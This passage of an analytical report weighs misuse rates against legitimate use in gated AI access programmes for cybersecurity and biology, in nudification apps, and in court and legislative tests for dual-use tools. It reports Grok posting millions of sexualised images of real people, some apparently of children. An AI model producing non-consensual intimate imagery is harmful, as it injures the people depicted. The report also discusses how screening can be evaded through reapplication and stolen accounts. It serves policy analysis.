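In an invented example, 10,000 people apply for access and 20 of them are malicious. The company admits 90% of the legitimate applicants and 10% of the malicious ones:

| Group | Legitimate | Malicious | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9,980 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Admitted | 8,982 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Turned away | 998 | 18 | 1.8% |

The company still doesn't know which of the admitted users are malicious, but the misuse rate among those it turned away is about eighty times the rate among those it admitted. Even so, 98% of the people it turned away are honest.

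The odds that an admitted user is malicious depend on the ratio of the two pass rates. If 10% of malicious applicants and 90% of legitimate ones pass, those odds fall to one ninth of what they were before screening. A stricter programme that admitted 5% of malicious applicants and 45% of legitimate ones would have the same misuse rate, but it would turn away 5,489 legitimate applicants instead of 998. To do better, a company needs checks that legitimate applicants pass much more easily than malicious ones do. A passport check may not be one of them, since most criminals have passports, though some will hesitate to show them.

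### What the programmes check and unlock

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at first loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that in October the company combined it with Project Glasswing, which had given organisations securing critical software access to Mythos. The programmes now offer these levels of access:

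| Programme and tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cybersecurity models, for penetration testing and exploit development |
| Cyber Verification, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
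| Cyber Verification, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Cyber Verification, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| Life Sciences Verification | Life science researchers | Advanced capabilities of Mythos 5.2 |

Checks on individuals mostly confirm their identity. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals show a government photo ID, describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also checks identity and requires a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device used for logging in. An independent researcher who passes Anthropic's checks can use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model, for defensive work. OpenAI is more cautious with its newest models and keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol for Blue users.

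Organisations that want help with offensive security work have to show what they do. A penetration testing firm can give Anthropic an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ two certified testers. It must also supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. These checks probably separate testers from criminals better than a passport check does, because faking a firm with certified staff and a client takes more work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the Specialized tier.

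Basic access can be quick. After a classifier interrupted a programming session, Van de Meer (2026) applied, passed an identity check and got access the same day. The German blog post describing this, *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, predates the October changes.

Some uses remain off limits to approved users. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule stops only attackers who state their intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) likewise bans stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and unauthorised testing. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work, which matters to penetration testing firms because they work mostly for clients.

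Approval for cybersecurity doesn't loosen Anthropic's biology safeguards. Researchers who need those loosened apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic describes as a route to Mythos 5.2 for vetted scientists. Anthropic's page on the model doesn't list the checks or what remains blocked. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* gives the rules for a separate subscription plan, under which a principal investigator at an academic or non-profit institution gets verified and can then add the rest of the lab. Using the same rules for hazardous biology would exclude vaccine companies and leave the investigator to judge each lab member.

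### Second attempts

Rejected applicants have few ways to challenge a decision. Anthropic lets them keep using its general models and reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt, but its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

Allowing second attempts helps honest applicants but weakens the screening. In the invented example, if everyone the company turned away applied again with the same chances, it would admit 898 more honest people and about two more attackers. That may be worthwhile, but further rounds would mostly help attackers because nearly all the honest applicants would already have been admitted. An attacker with an independent 10% chance every week would have a 99.6% chance of getting in within a year. A company can lower that chance by keeping a record of why it rejected each applicant.

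An incident in August shows how hard it is to count wrongful rejections. Some OpenAI users lost their Blue access because of a technical fault, and the company asked them to verify again. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, several users report failing the new check, and one says that three failures blocked any further attempt. OpenAI may have wrongly rejected honest people, but it says the fault was in its verification process, so some of the original approvals may have been mistaken.

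### When access raises the uplift

Screening achieves less if the people who pass it get a more dangerous tool. If the unlocked model gives attackers ten times the uplift, the two who get in can do as much expected harm as all 20 could before. Expected harm is even higher if the other 18 keep using the ordinary model, as rejected applicants can at both companies. If an attacker with the ordinary model does one unit of expected harm, the total rises from 20 units to 38.

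Honest users also benefit more from the stronger model. If their benefit rises tenfold too, each of the 8,982 honest users admitted gains an additional nine times the benefit they got from the ordinary model, while expected harm rises by 18 units. The programme then does more good than harm if an attacker's expected harm with the ordinary model is less than about 4,500 times an honest user's benefit from it.

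A tenfold rise is plausible for the higher tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced techniques, such as combining exploits or bypassing login checks. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests with the usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. These figures measure how often the models comply, not how much uplift they provide.

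The two tiers seem to need different checks. Blue access adds almost nothing on the most dangerous requests, so an identity check and a security key may be enough for it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the Red model complied with a request for a Mac program that avoids the system's password prompts and decrypts cookies from the Chrome browser, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue access. A thief could use such a program to get into someone's accounts. For Red users, the main protection against theft is OpenAI's judgment of the customer and any monitoring afterwards.

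### Enrolment as a floor on legitimate demand

Neither company appears to have published how many people have applied to its programmes, or been approved or rejected. The closest OpenAI has come is stating an aim in April, when its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company was expanding to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a plan.

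Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that Anthropic's Glasswing programme started with about 50 organisations and was adding around 150. Anthropic is moving these members into the Specialized tier. It gives no comparable figures for its other cybersecurity tiers or the life sciences programme. It says high demand is delaying Red Team reviews, but delays also depend on how many reviewers there are.

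If each of the 200 organisations filled 25 places, 5,000 people would have Specialized access, less than 5% of the roughly 109,000 security testers estimated earlier. Enrolment includes only people who heard about a programme, qualified, applied and passed, so it gives only a lower bound on legitimate demand. Students and hobbyists may never apply, and a small firm may decide that the paperwork is more trouble than the occasional blocked request. OpenAI excludes some regions and anyone under 18. Other people may not want to give an AI company their identity papers. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks.

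Many organisations benefit from the models without enrolling. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how partners such as Accenture and IBM use the models to protect customers without giving them access. One approved partner could therefore represent hundreds of companies that need the capability.

Enrolment figures can also be too high. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers every user, including those who never do security work. Some people may apply only to avoid false positives. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its general models block most cyber work. If the company loosened those blocks, fewer people would probably apply, even though their needs would be the same. A better lower bound would include only verified people who had used an unlocked capability for legitimate work, and would count anyone enrolled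 with both companies only once.

A small number of users can also account for a lot of the benefit. According to Claims Journal, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because it surveyed only some of the partners. The benefit depends on how many of these flaws are fixed, so a count of 200 organisations is a very poor measure of it.

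### The proposal to control access by topic

Wybitul's 2025 proposal would make verification more specific than either cybersecurity programme does. A company would refuse grey-zone requests by default and decide which credentials to require for each category of knowledge. In its biology example, basic knowledge needs no verification, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins needs a biosafety certificate. If a classifier could not clearly place an answer in one category, the company could allow the answer but keep more detailed records.

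Wybitul rightly argues that offering verification for requests a company already refuses can only help honest users, who can accept the refusal or prove who they are. Wybitul also argues that safety need not suffer, because the company can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. This second claim is too optimistic. In the invented example, the checks stop 90% of attackers, but a complete block would stop all of them. The two who get in can now do harm that the refusals used to prevent.

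Verification could also cover requests that models now answer. Attackers would then find it harder to split a harmful project into innocent questions, because they would need credentials to get answers. Wybitul thinks the burden is acceptable for pathogen biology. An identity check costs less than $2 per user, and even a crude system that required verification for every pathogen question would affect only about 0.85% of queries.

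For a virologist, the share could be far higher. The 0.85% is also rough, because Wybitul estimated it by searching the topics of Claude conversations for word fragments such as "neuro", "immune" and "genet", which would include plenty of biology unrelated to pathogens. The data came from free and Pro users and left out businesses that might ask many more such questions.

### Insiders, stolen accounts and states

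Checking credentials is a good defence only if attackers have trouble getting them, and insiders already have them. By Righetti's figures, AI help with building viruses would have to be worth about $176,000 a year to each honest researcher with a doctorate to offset the harm from malicious ones. With the pass rates in the invented example, this would fall to about $20,000. But a malicious virologist at a real institute has the same kind of doctorate, employer and biosafety certificate as an honest colleague. If both passed equally often, the figure would stay at $176,000, even though the company had turned away a tenth of the honest researchers.

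Stolen accounts can also undo the screening. If criminals took over 0.2% of the 8,984 admitted accounts, they would have 18, bringing the number in malicious hands back to 20. Verified accounts are also more attractive to steal than ordinary ones. This is a good reason for OpenAI to require security keys, and for Anthropic to bar Defense users, from 15 December 2026, from using long-lived API keys, the codes that let software log in. OpenAI's terms also make most customers cover its liabilities to third parties if someone misuses their approved credentials. A large bank would have a lot to lose, but a small firm may be unable to pay.

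People working for a state can have genuine identity papers and a real employer. In October, Anthropic stated on its *Cyber Verification Program* page that it considers whether someone could divert a capability or compel an organisation to share access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These rules could exclude some of the state-linked scientists discussed earlier, but also civilian colleagues whose work is harmless.

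Both companies accept some government users, and the US government helps decide who gets Anthropic's Specialized access. An American government team could therefore be counted as legitimate while a foreign one doing the same work is not.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The programme pages don't say how many verified users the companies have caught misusing their access in 2026, so they give no misuse rate to compare with the rate among ordinary users. The number of accounts that lost access would be a poor substitute, because it would include those affected by OpenAI's technical fault in August.

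### Unequal access

Large organisations have an advantage in these programmes. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 early participants, eight of which were banks or investment firms. OpenAI also gave grants to smaller security companies and said it wanted the programme to include non-profits and teams with limited resources. But freelance penetration testers can't apply as individuals to either company's tier for exploit development.

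Wybitul recognises that requiring certificates could exclude honest researchers in countries where certificates aren't available, and suggests that companies approve these researchers manually in the meantime. OpenAI prefers automated, objective criteria because it doesn't think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Automated checks can reduce favouritism, but they can also reject good researchers who lack the right documents. This is a particular risk for OpenAI's applicants, because its support staff can't correct the result.

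Some people who don't qualify can still get the results they need. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can direct a model themselves. The company therefore lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos and get a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't ask it for an exploit. An attacker could submit someone else's open-source code to learn its flaws, but would have to find another way to exploit them.

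## Nudification apps and the law on tools used mainly for harm

Nudification software turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of that person naked. Most people who use it probably do so without the consent of the person in the photograph, whereas most people who want hazardous help in cybersecurity and biology probably have lawful reasons. Britain made supplying nudification software a crime in June 2026, and a European Union ban began to apply on 2 December. Neither law relies on a count of harmful uses, although such counts sometimes mattered in older laws on video recorders, file-sharing programs and hacking tools.

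### Counts of apps, visitors and victims

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, counted 34 providers of nudified images in 2023 and estimated that they had 24 million visitors that September. In 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, found 85 nudification websites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month, and estimated that they earned up to $36 million a year. The two lists covered different sites, so the lower visitor figure doesn't show that demand fell. Many visitors may have left without making an image.

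App store figures are harder to interpret. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, which monitors technology companies, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in pictures. The apps had about 705 million downloads in total. But many of them were general apps for making videos or swapping faces, so most of the downloads may have had nothing to do with nudity.

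*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the forum 4chan, describes an audit of 20 websites that charged for nudification. Their features ranged from undressing people to showing them in sexual positions. Another audit, of 29 undressing apps, found that their design, marketing and pricing encouraged people to make sexual images of others without consent. Neither audit measured what customers did, so the belief that these services are used mostly for harm rests on what they offer.

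Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for a study published in 2024. About 2.2% said they had been victims of fake sexual imagery, and 1.8% admitted targeting someone else with it. Both figures are probably too low, since victims may not know that an image exists and perpetrators have a reason to lie. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in 2024, and 6% said someone had made a fake nude of them.

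IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes reports from British under-18s to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove abuse images. The number of reports can't be turned into a rate, because it includes only children who sought help. None of these sources counts legitimate use, so they measure harm but not the share of use that is misuse.

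### The images people requested from Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

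They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images to estimate how many were sexual. One detected images containing women and the other classified those images as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, classified 12,995 (65%) of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, used Google's Gemini model to label another 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53%. TechSpot reports a higher estimate, 85%, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who examined a single day of Grok's posts.

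The definitions explain more of the difference between these results than chance does, since chance explains very little with samples this large. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its count would have included Musk's picture of himself. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at the prompts. CCDH therefore could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist.

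CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample, which it scaled up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is a very large number for 11 days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image CCDH called sexualised would meet a legal definition of abuse material.

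*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) came closer to measuring misuse because it examined what users had asked for. Its dataset was about 2 million public conversations with Grok, collected between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images could still be retrieved from 50,041. The model Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have requested and received a sexualised image of a real person. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, about 3% of the conversations with retrievable images.

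| Period | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| 29 December–8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| 1–7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations | Sexualised images of real people, made on request | 3% |

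X had changed its rules before the last study began. On 8 January it limited image creation to paying users, and a week later it said it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. The craze may also have faded by itself, and Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 65% to 3% was due to X's safeguards.

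The 3% figure is probably somewhat low. To test Qwen3.5, the researchers checked 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had not. Their reported recall of about 98% is consistent with one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. If 1% of all the roughly 47,400 unflagged conversations were missed cases, there would be about 470 of them, which would raise the rate to 4%. Another 1,436 conversations had images that were no longer available, some perhaps because X had removed them for breaking its rules. If all of those conversations were abusive and Qwen3.5 had missed no cases, the rate would be 5.8%.

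The study also left out requests that Grok refused, so it measures successful misuse instead of demand. It could not include private use either. In January, Conger and colleagues found that X's restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images without anyone else seeing the request.

A small group accounted for much of the misuse. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, 4.2% of those who had requested images, and nine of these users were responsible for a fifth of the cases. Banning those nine might have prevented hundreds of images, provided they didn't open new accounts.

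### Image editors and undressing apps

Fontana and colleagues could not ask the people in the images whether they had consented. As a proxy, they checked how each user referred to the person depicted. In 57 cases users presented themselves as that person, and in the other 1,469 they referred to someone else. The proxy can be wrong in both directions, since a user can lie about being the person in the photograph and a couple may agree to edit each other's pictures. Treating the 1,469 as misuse gives very different rates depending on what is being judged:

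| What is being judged | Conversations | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on X as a whole | 2,039,067 | 0.07% |
| Grok's image generation | 50,041 | 2.9% |
| Sexualised images of real people | 1,526 | 96% |

As with Tor and Bitcoin, the misuse rate depends on the denominator, but here different denominators also correspond to different products. A general image editor resembles the middle row, because people also use it to restore old photographs or make jokes. A service sold only for undressing people gets almost entirely the kind of requests in the last row, and its misuse rate is probably similar to that row's if its customers behave like Grok's users.

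Sexualised and intimate images have legitimate uses. A clothes shop can show customers how an outfit would look on them, and a surgeon can simulate the result of an operation. Artists may work with nude models, and adult performers may edit pictures of themselves. All of them can ask the person shown for consent or use an invented body, except in medical emergencies, when the patient may be unable to answer. People testing whether a safeguard works can use images of volunteers or of people who don't exist. Requiring consent therefore hinders honest users very little, whereas a penetration tester or virologist often needs the same hazardous answer as an attacker.

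An answer also leads to harm more directly in nudification than in those fields. Someone who gets advice about a virus still needs a laboratory, but a fake nude can hurt the person it depicts as soon as somebody posts it, and Grok posted such images automatically. In 2021, researchers who interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse found that the harms included isolation and broken relationships as well as immediate distress. The chance of damage per request, *q*, is therefore high unless the user would have made the same image with another tool.

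Suppose, for illustration, that an honest edit is worth $5, an abusive one does $200 of harm, and half the abusers would otherwise have used another tool. Each abusive request adds $100 of expected harm, so the break-even misuse rate is 4.8%. For the 50,041 image conversations, the benefit is about $243,000 and the harm about $147,000, so the editor should stay available. For the 1,526 sexualised images alone, the benefit is $285 and the harm is still about $147,000.

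A filter would do better than either banning the editor or leaving it unrestricted. If X had blocked everything that Qwen3.5 flagged, it would have stopped the 1,469 abusive edits and 1,174 other requests, which would have cost honest users less than $6,000. About 58% of the model's flags were correct, but that share would be much lower if misuse were rare.

### The European ban

The EU treats general editors and undressing apps differently. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds to the AI Act a ban on AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

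A company may not sell or launch a system in the EU if the system is intended to make such material. The ban also covers a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical changes. An undressing app is banned because of its purpose, but a general-purpose image generator is lawful if its provider takes adequate steps to prevent abuse and to correct any that people observe or report.

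These steps can include removing certain images from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on complaints. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from generating the material or make that sufficiently less likely. The steps that are reasonable depend on the system, including whether its developer has released it for public download. A company that sells a tool for making consensual intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

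The misuse rate is not formally part of this test. A provider whose system produced abuse in only 0.07% of conversations could still break the law if the abuse was easy to reproduce and the safeguards were poor. Showing that many of its customers had permission would not help an undressing app unless it could reliably collect proof of that permission. Regulators might still use the rate as evidence of how well the safeguards work.

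The ban applies to users only if they use a system to make the prohibited material, so honest users of a badly protected system don't violate it. The AI Act also exempts people acting privately rather than as part of their work, so most individuals who make fake nudes would be subject to criminal law instead.

Many of the Grok images would also fall outside the ban, which covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts but not a realistic picture of someone in a bikini. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, only 42% of the sexualised conversations involved removing clothes or otherwise exposing more of the body, and not all of those images would have shown intimate parts. A provider could comply with the law and still have a misuse rate that the people in the photographs would consider high.

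*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If the 85 websites that Indicator found were separate small companies, their average revenue would be at most about $420,000, and 7% of that is about $30,000. The fine is therefore a much stronger threat to a company like xAI than to a typical undressing site. Losing access to customers or payment services would matter more to such a site than the fine.

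It is too early to know how the ban will work in practice. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Vergnolle argues that the Grok case tests whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has. The Commission was already investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to manage the risks they create.

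Some evidence supports this concern about enforcement. In an earlier audit of X, researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to the platform and saw no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images led to quick removals. A study of three forums after the United States introduced a law against such images found that the law had not suppressed activity there. If responses after the fact work this badly, there is a stronger case for preventing people from making the images, although a ban on apps won't stop those who run open models on their own computers.

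### Britain's offence of supplying the tools

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The offence has applied since 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. A court decides what the thing is for by considering what a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances. A supplier therefore can't escape liability just by saying in the terms of service that an undressing app is for entertainment.

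The supplier has a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent. In effect, Parliament presumed that a tool for making fake intimate images is harmful and left the supplier to show otherwise. Other defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the work of Ofcom, the online safety regulator. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on applying the offence but is not binding law.

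### Video recorders and file sharing

Courts have been more protective of tools with mixed uses. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the film studios Universal and Disney argued that Sony was responsible for copyright infringement by people who taped television programmes on its Betamax recorder. Each side had surveyed several hundred owners in 1978, and both surveys found that most owners mainly used the machine for time-shifting, or recording a programme to watch once later and then erase.

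In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners used their machines for time-shifting at least half the time. In Sony's survey, 96% had recorded programmes they would otherwise have missed, and more than 80% watched at least as much ordinary television as before. In both surveys, many owners had also built up libraries of tapes, a use that was harder to defend than time-shifting.

How much of this recording was legitimate depended on whether time-shifting without permission was lawful. Sports leagues, religious broadcasters and some others did not object to taping, but their programmes made up only about 9% of recordings. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that time-shifting at home was fair use even without permission. Most recording then counted as lawful rather than doubtful, although nobody's behaviour had changed. Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 search for software flaws similarly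 increased the number of requests counted as legitimate.

The court also adopted a rule from patent law that a company isn't liable merely for selling a product that customers use to infringe, so long as the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most uses don't have to be lawful, and possible future uses count. The dissenting judges would have given more weight to the share of use that was lawful. They wanted the lower court to find out whether a significant portion of the recording was lawful, and they would have allowed liability if virtually all of it was unlawful.

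The Supreme Court returned to the question in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast distributed free programs that let people copy files from each other's computers. A statistician hired by the film and music companies estimated that about 75% of the available files were infringing and another 15% probably were. The defendants disputed the method and argued that some copyright owners allowed free copying. The estimate also counted available files rather than downloads.

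Six of the nine judges discussed the remaining 10% in separate opinions. Three thought there was too little evidence of lawful use to protect the companies. The other three thought that 10% was close enough to the 9% of authorised recordings in the Sony case, and that lawful sharing was likely to grow. The percentage settled little because the legal rule didn't specify how large it had to be.

The full court avoided the disagreement by deciding the case on intent. It held unanimously that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the object of promoting that infringement. Grokster and StreamCast had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service notorious for piracy. They had not tried to develop filters, and their advertising revenue rose with use of the software. The court said that a lack of filters would not be enough by itself to make a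 company liable. Under this rule, an undressing site that advertises pictures of classmates or colleagues would face liability whatever its customers did, while a general image editor with the same technical ability might not.

### Hacking tools in Britain

Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a tool while intending that someone use it for hacking, or believing that someone is likely to. The law could threaten honest security companies, because almost any testing tool can help a criminal. The Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, therefore tells its prosecutors to consider several questions when judging how likely a tool was to be misused:

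- Did somebody develop it primarily, deliberately and solely to commit a computer crime?
- Is it widely available commercially, through legitimate channels?
- Do people widely use it for legitimate purposes, and does it have a substantial number of installations?
- How does its use in the offence compare with its original purpose?

The question about wide legitimate use comes closest to measuring the legitimate share, but it depends on the amount of legitimate use, not the fraction. A program with 100,000 honest users would have wide legitimate use even if it also had 200,000 criminal ones, while a specialised tool with only 50 users would not, even if all of them were honest. Commercial attack tools such as Cobalt Strike do well on these questions even though criminals use cracked copies.

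The guidance also recognises that the security industry produces dual-use tools, and tells prosecutors to establish criminal intent. This requirement protects people who publish such tools in good faith. It is less suited to AI models, which may help with thousands of tasks and whose developers seldom know what a particular user intends.

### The tests applied to a rare catastrophe

The tests give different weight to the share of harmful use, the supplier's intent and the severity of the harm:

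| Test | What mainly decides the case | Weight of the legitimate share | Weight of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sony* | Whether the product can have substantial lawful uses | Some, but a minority can be enough | None |
| *Grokster* | Whether the supplier promoted infringement | Background evidence | None |
| UK guidance on hacking tools | The tool's purpose and the supplier's intent or belief | Wide lawful use is one factor | None in the questions about tools |
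| UK offence on fake intimate images | What a reasonable person thinks the tool is for, and the steps taken to prevent abuse | None stated | Settled by Parliament in advance |
| EU nudification ban | The system's purpose, or foreseeable abuse without adequate safeguards | None stated | Settled by lawmakers in advance |

The hazardous technique from the beginning of the report would pass most of these tests easily, even though its expected harm was $1 billion and its benefit only $20 million. All but 100 of the million requests for it were for lawful uses, so *Sony* would protect it. Its developer advertises to scientists and doesn't encourage attacks, so the developer lacks the kind of intent found in *Grokster*. A prosecutor using the guidance on hacking tools would find wide legitimate use and ordinary commercial sale.

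The older tests don't account for this because courts and prosecutors developed them for harms that are frequent and individually limited. Each illegal copy of a film does roughly the same damage, so the number of copies is a fair guide to the total, and the copyright owner can sue afterwards and recover money. But in an epidemic, a single user could cause nearly all the harm, and no company could compensate the victims.

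The Computer Misuse Act takes severity into account when punishing attackers. Since 2015, someone whose hacking causes or risks loss of life can face life imprisonment. But the maximum sentence for supplying a hacking tool is two years, and prosecutors ask the same questions about the tool's legitimate use whether it could deface a website or shut down a hospital.

The EU's safeguards test is the easiest to adapt, because a provider can be liable even if it means no harm and nearly all its customers are honest. A regulator could check whether a model reproducibly gives dangerous instructions, and wouldn't have to wait for someone to use them. Defining which answers to forbid is harder. With nudification, lawmakers could describe the forbidden image and allow it if the person depicted consents, but there is no equivalent way to separate permitted from forbidden explanations of how a virus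 evades immunity.

A version for catastrophic risks would also have to specify how good the safeguards need to be. In the example, a filter that stopped 90% of malicious requests would reduce the expected harm to $100 million, still five times the benefit. It would have to stop 98% to break even, assuming it blocked no honest users. A 90% filter might be more than enough for a less dangerous capability, so regulators would need estimates of *q* and *H* to decide what "sufficiently reduce" means for each capability.
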